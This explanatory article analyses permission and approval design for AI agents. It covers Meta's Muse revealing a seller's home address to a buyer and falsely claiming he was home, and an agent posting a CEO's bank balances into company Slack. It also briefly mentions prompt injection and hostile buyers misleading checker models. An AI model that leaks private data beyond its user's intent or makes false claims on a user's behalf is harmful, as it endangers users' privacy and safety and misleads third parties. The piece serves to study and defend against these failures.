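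Catching the unapproved sale depends on how the agent accepts offers. If it has to press a button marked "accept", code can recognise that action and ask the user to approve it. If it writes "Sure, come by at nine" in a chat, a checker has to understand the sentence. That would probably take a second language model, which could make mistakes and which a hostile buyer could try to mislead. Meta calls Sentinel an agent but doesn't say in its launch post whether Sentinel uses a language model to make decisions.

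Meta could avoid some of this interpretation by treating an address the way it treats a password. Muse would write its reply with a blank where the address goes, and Sentinel would fill it in only after the user had approved that buyer and that time. Muse couldn't reveal an address it didn't have, however the buyer phrased the question. The protection would be weaker for users who let Muse read their email, since most inboxes contain dozens of delivery notices with the owner's address.

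Haggling makes price rules difficult to enforce with code, even though they seem ideal for it, as Joan's fare rule did. Suppose Joan is selling a bicycle and her minimum is $300. A buyer asks, "Would you take $200?" and her agent answers, "That could work." The answer contains no number, so a program that compares prices in outgoing messages with her minimum would let it through.

A later check could still stop the sale at $200, but by then the buyer knows that Joan may go lower and has little reason to offer $300. To prevent this, the agent could choose only whether to accept, refuse or make a counteroffer, while ordinary code compares the price with her minimum and writes the reply. But that would make her agent a rigid negotiator, and Meta advertises Muse partly on its ability to negotiate a higher price for a used car.

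Muse's message "Yep, I'm here!" is the hardest to catch. It contains no private data or price, and it would be ordinary in most conversations about a pickup. It was wrong only because Robb was out. A checker would either need to know his location, which means sharing it with another program, or have to block any claim Muse made about his whereabouts. Robb complained that Muse was "almost like teasing the guy". He had more reason to be annoyed by this message than by the one with his address, since nothing in his template could have told Muse that he was at home.

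Meta has published a simpler test for developers, called the Agents Rule of Two. According to a summary reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, the rule is based on three conditions: whether an agent processes untrustworthy input, whether it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and whether it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs to do all three should work under supervision, for example with a human approving its actions.

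Muse needed all three to sell Robb's keyboard. It read messages from strangers, had his address and sent replies. Meta wrote the rule to limit the damage from prompt injection, but human approval would have helped just as much with this buyer's honest question. Meta could argue that Sentinel provides the supervision, but no person looks at a message before it goes out once a standing permission covers it.

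### Bank balances in a company Slack

A permission that is harmless alone can also cause trouble when a user combines it with another. In October 2026, *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) reported that Shane Mac, a chief executive, had connected his bank account to Grok Bot, an agent from Elon Musk's SpaceXSI. His balances and spending then appeared in Slack, his company's messaging service. Ancell traces the leak to agents that shared one cloud computer. In what appears to be the same case, *Man Says He Was Mortified* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes the owner as writing that an agent had "posted my personal bank balances into our company Slack".

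Robb wanted buyers to have his address eventually, so Muse's mistake was partly one of timing. Mac's colleagues, however, never had any reason to see his bank balance. Yet a user could sensibly let an agent read a bank account to help manage a budget, and post to Slack to help with office work. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok Bot's Finance Integration Puts AI Inside Your Bank and Brokerage* (2026) shows how easily users can grant access to a bank account. From 26 September, they could link bank, card and investment accounts and ask the bot to help manage their spending.

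A checker that looked only at the Slack post would see an app the agent may use and an action it may take. To catch the leak, it would also have to know where the figures came from. A program can keep track of this by labelling data:

1. When an agent reads a bank account, the program labels the data "bank" and records that only the owner may receive it.
2. The program gives the same label to anything the model writes afterwards, because it can't tell which words depend on the balance.
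3. Before a post goes out, the checker compares the label with the recipients. Colleagues in Slack aren't on the list, so it blocks the post.

This method is reliable because nobody has to interpret the message, but it is crude. After reading her bank account, Joan's agent would need a fresh session with no bank data in it just to tell her colleagues that she was running late. The labels also have to stay attached when one agent saves a file and another opens it, which is easy to get wrong on a computer that several agents share.

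Separating the agents is simpler. In *Team Bots* (2026), SpaceXSI describes bots that a team can share and invite into Slack, and promises that each person's conversations, context and memories stay separate. That addresses what the bot remembers about people, but agents on one computer may also exchange data through files. Meta gives every user a separate machine, which keeps out other people's agents but doesn't separate Joan's bank account from her office messages if she connects both to the same Muse. For that she would need two agents, one for money and one for work, with no shared storage.

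### The argument over prompts

Meta executives told Axios that the company lets users approve actions in advance to avoid approval fatigue, which can make people less safe. Muse asks for approval before more sensitive actions and goes ahead with lower-risk ones that the user has already authorised.

Critics worry more about how much a single approval can cover. Veronica Rivera, who studies security and privacy at Georgia Tech, compares using an agent to "handing someone your keys and a to-do list", and says the risk depends on which keys. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto points out that an agent with access to a credit card can read its whole transaction history within seconds, and that withdrawing access later doesn't take back what the agent has seen. Arntz, who writes for the security company Malwarebytes, warns that an agent allowed to send automatic replies may treat that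 permission as covering the release of private details or agreeing to a meeting on the user's behalf.

Both sides can be right, because the number of prompts depends on what triggers them. Suppose Joan sells ten things, each attracts eight buyers and her agent sends each buyer five replies. Approving every reply would take 400 prompts, and she would stop reading them long before the end. But she only needs to invite one buyer per item to her home. If the agent asked her once per sale, showing the price, buyer, time and address together, she would see about ten prompts. Meta's argument is a good reason not to ask about every reply, but it hardly applies to asking once per sale.

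The weak point in Meta's approach is that it assumes "previously authorised" and "lower-risk" go together. Robb had authorised replies in advance, and most replies on Marketplace are harmless, but the same "always allow" that covered "Yes, it's still available" also covered his home address. Sentinel would have needed a separate category for messages that reveal where someone lives, and a rule that a general permission to reply doesn't cover them.

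### Repairing an "always allow" permission

Before a user clicks "always allow", the program could restate the permission in plain words and give an example. For Robb's template, the message might have read: "Muse may accept offers and send your home address to any buyer, without telling you first. Example: 'Deal. Come to 14 Elm Street at nine tonight.'" Few people would approve that as readily as a request for access to Marketplace. Ordinary code should insert the real address from the template, so that the model doesn't write the description of its own permission.

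An example works well when it shows the risky case. If the screen had shown Muse confirming that the keyboard was still available, Robb would have learned nothing useful and might have felt reassured. The program should therefore show the message that discloses the most information the permission allows. Even then, users see this screen during setup, when they want to get started and have no particular buyer in mind, and some won't read it.

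Asking again before the first real disclosure avoids this problem because the user sees an actual request. Muse would have told Robb that a named buyer wanted his address for a pickup that night, and he would have known at once that he wouldn't be home. But Muse would need to ask again for each new recipient. If it asked only the first time it ever sent the address, Robb's approval of one buyer would let it send the address to every later buyer without asking.

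The cost is a delay while the user is busy or asleep. The formula for the net value of a question gives a rough idea of when that is worth it. Suppose Joan is selling a lamp for $80, and one buyer in ten gives up while waiting for her answer. If she then lost the whole $80, the delay would cost her $8 on average, plus perhaps $1 of her attention. Suppose also that she would pay $500 to avoid an unwelcome stranger at her door, and that being asked would let her prevent it. Then

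net value of asking = $500 × chance that the visit is unwelcome − $9

The result is positive whenever that chance exceeds 1.8%. An agent that has just started selling things for her can't put the chance anywhere near that low. People who live with small children or have reason to fear someone would put the harm far above $500, and Robb said the episode could have gone much worse if the stranger had turned up at a more vulnerable person's house.

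Expiring permissions protect people who forget to revoke them. If Joan allows her agent to give buyers her address while she is selling the bicycle, that permission should end with the sale, so that it doesn't still apply when she lists a sofa a year later. Automatic expiry would also match what some participants in Malkin, Wagner and Egelman's voice assistant study expected. Muse already lets users limit a permission to a period or a transaction, according to Axios, but a thirty-day limit would not have helped Robb, whose buyer arrived within a day.

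Apple said in October that it would add new controls to the Mac's operating system because agents have broad access to mail, messages and browsing history, according to the Associated Press. Such controls can limit what an agent reads from a Mac, but they are unlikely to affect a permission like Robb's, since Muse runs in Meta's cloud and he had given it the address himself.

For now, the surest protection is to give the agent fewer permissions and less personal information. Arntz recommends turning off automatic sending if an agent only needs to help write replies, and using a public meeting place for pickups. Joan could put the corner café in her template instead of her home address. Her agent might still accept a bad offer or promise that she was there when she wasn't, but the buyer would go to the café rather than her home.
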